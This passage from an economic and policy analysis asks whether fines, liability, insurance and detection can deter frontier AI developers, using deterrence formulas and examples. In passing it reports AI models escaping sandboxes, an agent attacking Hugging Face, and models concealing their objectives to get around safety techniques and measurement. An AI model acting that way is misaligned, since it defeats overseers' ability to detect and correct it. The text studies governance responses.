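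Suppose a disaster would cause $500 billion of damage, and a $3 billion precaution would make it one percentage point less likely. The precaution would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, so it is worth buying. But a company with $212 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it only about $2.1 billion on average. The company would do better to skip it, even if it knew that a court would hold it liable for all the damage.

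The company's owners would also lose its future profits, so they have somewhat more reason to be careful than in the example. But others besides the victims would have claims on the $212 billion. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure.

AI could cause harm that no sum of money can repair. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Courts can't collect a fine after a disaster that nobody survives, and they might struggle to collect one after a much smaller disaster. Executives would also be among the victims, so if fear of the disaster itself hasn't made them careful, the prospect of a fine afterwards won't either.

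Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that inspected precautions and charged more where they were poor would make carelessness expensive before anyone was hurt. But insurers would need to judge the precautions and pay the claims, and Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that insurers might also lack the expertise. Compulsory cover for smaller losses could still help, because an insurer liable for the first few billion dollars would want to inspect many of the precautions that also guard against catastrophe.

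Another approach is to charge developers for near misses. If one escape in a thousand would end in a $500 billion disaster, charging $500 million for every escape would cost a developer as much on average as full liability, and the developer could afford each payment. But nobody knows the ratio, and a charge this large would give developers a powerful reason to hide their escapes. At $500 million each, the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general would have cost it at least $40 billion.

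Regulators can punish risky conduct before any harm occurs, as the four laws mostly do, and a developer can afford these fines. The judgment-proof problem therefore weakens these laws much less than it weakens lawsuits after a disaster. But the fines are still too small to make developers take the most expensive precautions. To make a developer spend $3 billion on precautions, a regulator would have to threaten an expected penalty above that amount, which is twice the largest fine the Commission could impose on a company with OpenAI's current revenue.

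### Violations that nobody chose

Becker's model and the pollution studies treat violations as decisions, but equipment also breaks by accident, and nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face.

A threatened penalty can influence an event like this only through the precautions a company takes beforehand. Suppose a precaution costs c and reduces the chance of an escape from q₀ to q₁. If the law punishes escapes, a developer that cares only about money will take the precaution when:

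c < (q₀ − q₁) × d × w × F

For example, a more secure sandbox might cost €20 million and reduce the chance of an escape from 10% to 6%. In the theory section's example, a developer that had seen one fine put the expected penalty for a violation at €59 million. The sandbox would save it 4% of that, or about €2.4 million, so it wouldn't buy one. If the law instead required the sandbox, going without it would be a deliberate violation with an expected penalty of €59 million, so the developer would buy one, even though the regulator, the fine and its own beliefs hadn't changed.

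This is a strong argument for rules about what companies do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for related reasons that regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities instead of narrowly on the properties of its models. They point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to assess.

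A drawback of rules about precautions is that somebody has to know which precautions work. A developer required to build a particular type of sandbox can comply without looking for better methods, while one that pays for every escape has a reason to look for them. SB 53 lets developers choose their own precautions.

A developer may not know which precautions work. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The models also write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the precautions. A developer that fears the penalty might therefore spend heavily on safety and still have a model escape. The only reliable way to avoid the penalty would be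 not to train or run the model, and a fine would have to be enormous to make that worthwhile.

Fines don't deter the AI agents themselves, which have no money to lose. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

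There is no equivalent of the paper mills' monthly discharge figures for an AI model's safety, and most of the evidence about its safety is on the developer's own computers.

Companies can also design their technology to leave less evidence for regulators to find. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give the example of encrypted messaging. A company that can't read its users' messages can't hand them over to a regulator. Yew and Judge argue that encryption can protect users and obstruct regulators at the same time. A frontier developer might similarly have good security reasons for keeping fewer records of what its agents did.

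Technology can also help companies through the tests that developers use to measure a model's risks. Companies have cited the immaturity of these tests as a reason not to legislate in detail. Regulators then come to rely on voluntary standards and on measurements that the industry designs. A developer could then pass every test and still be taking risks that the tests don't measure.

Whistleblowers can expose some of the violations that a developer conceals. Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid developers to lie about following their frameworks or to punish employees who raise concerns. If lying were a separate offence, a developer that lied to hide a violation could be penalised for both. But employees can report only what someone has noticed, and Anthropic told investors that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as Claude took over more of the work.

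Incident reports and audits help too, within the limits described earlier. SB 53 also requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, though the developer still decides what the assessment covers.

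Embedded evaluators could see more. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November. If they raised the chance of detection from 30% to 60%, and regulators learned what they found, the expected penalty would double even if the maximum fine stayed the same. The developer with €50 million to gain would then comply if w exceeded 0.28, instead of 0.56.

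However, Anthropic invited these evaluators and could withdraw the invitation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself while companies race for customers and investors. Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay by asking for legislation on embedded evaluators and for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. An evaluator with a legal right to stay could report bad news without risking its access.

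Detection is also the only problem that belief in the threat can make worse, because a developer certain of punishment has the most reason to hide evidence.

### Few firms, all watching

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States in 2025. With so few companies, a regulator will have few cases. The theory section's example used an 8% chance that a violation would end in a fine before the regulator had acted. At that rate, if eight developers each committed one violation a year, the regulator would impose about one fine every 19 months. Lawyers could wait a decade for half a dozen examples of what the regulator punishes and how severely.

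Many of the factory managers in Thornton and colleagues' survey had missed cases against direct competitors, but no AI developer would. One fine would change all developers' estimates of the likelihood of a penalty at the same time, and each developer would know that the others had seen the fine.

News of a defeat in court would reach everyone just as quickly. Competitors also may not learn much from a single case, because they can easily find something unusual about it. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out, and its rivals might agree, since none of them attacked Hugging Face or signed OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general. These difficulties all concern how a developer comes to believe it will be punished. A developer that was already sure of punishment would not need more cases, at least until the memory faded.

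### Governments that need the developers

A government may be reluctant to punish a company whose models it relies on. It may also want its own country's developers to stay ahead of foreign ones. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and any American developer facing a penalty could use that argument to ask for leniency.

The American government has nevertheless acted against a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company rejected the military's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other suppliers and announced that it would no longer depend on one provider.

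A government can stop relying on one developer within a few months, as one did by switching to other AI companies, but it remains just as dependent on the industry. A threat against a single developer is therefore more believable than a threat against several at once.

The government punished Anthropic for restricting how people could use its models, not for developing them carelessly, so other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing an official request is more dangerous than neglecting a safety test. The courts haven't settled whether the punishment was lawful. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the department's designation of the company as a "supply-chain risk".

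The officials who enforce the four laws don't buy AI for the American military. The military's dependence on AI affects them indirectly, through pressure from Washington and the possibility that Congress will override state laws. This dependence lowers a developer's estimate of w but would not weaken a threat the developer already believed.

### The fear of falling behind

Rivalry between developers raises G, the gain from a violation. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A fine of 11 days' revenue will do little to deter a company that thinks its survival is at stake. Anthropic also told investors that more safety testing could harm its competitive position.

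Commercial pressure has limits, though. Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic alone postponed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. No law required this, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. He argues in an essay that a reputation for safety brings a company recruits and customers, which pushes competitors to match it. Six weeks may be about as much time as a company can give up for those benefits. In the same essay, Amodei asks the government to limit how fast all developers can move.

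A penalty that all developers believe in could remove much of the advantage of cutting corners. Suppose, as before, that a violation is worth €50 million to a developer whose rivals comply. If a rival is cutting corners, complying means losing customers to it, so the violation is worth €70 million. With an expected penalty of €59 million, each developer will comply if it thinks the others will and break the rule if it thinks they won't, so universal compliance and universal violation are both stable. Each developer's behaviour therefore depends on whether it believes the threat and whether it thinks its rivals do. A public fine is useful because every developer knows that the others have seen it. A private warning to each developer, however convincing, would leave it unsure whether its rivals believed the threat. An expected penalty above €70 million would deter each developer whatever it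 expected its rivals to do.

Developers can't easily solve this among themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. A law with a believable penalty would make an agreement unnecessary, but only among the companies it covers. A Chinese developer that sold nothing in Europe or the United States could ignore all four laws, and American developers would still feel competitive pressure from it.

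### How much each limit would matter if developers believed the threat

The table shows how much each limit, on its own, would reduce the deterrent effect in the examples above. It assumes the developer is certain it will be punished if the regulator detects a violation (w = 1). Most of the figures behind the percentages are invented, so the ranking of the limits is more informative than the exact percentages.

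| Limit | Example | Reduction in a believed threat | Does it also weaken belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | A fine due only after a disaster that nobody survives | 100% | Yes, for that fine |
| Size of the fine | SB 53's $1 million instead of €300 million | More than 99% | Little |
| Behaviour nobody chose | A fine for escapes, where a precaution prevents 4 in 100 | 96% | Little |
| Detection | The regulator finds 30% of violations | 70% | Yes, because it has fewer cases to bring |
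| Ability to pay | $500 billion of damage, $212 billion of assets | 58% | Little |
| Rivalry | The gain rises from €50 million to €70 million | 29% | Yes, if a company doubts that its rivals are afraid |
| Government dependence | A regulator hesitates to punish a supplier | None | Yes, strongly |
| Few firms | One fine every 19 months | None | Yes, at first |

Irreversible harm ranks first in the table only if the law penalizes developers after harm occurs and not before, and behaviour the developer did not choose ranks high only if the law punishes outcomes. The four laws mostly punish missing documents, broken promises and unreported incidents, so they avoid much of both problems. As these laws stand, the small American fines and the low chance of detection would weaken deterrence most, even if developers believed the threat.

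Legislators could raise the fines with a single amendment, although those in California and New York have so far moved in the other direction. Detection will take longer to improve, because it requires skilled people with access to the developers' systems. Higher fines would also give developers more reason to hide violations, so raising them without improving access might achieve less than legislators expect.
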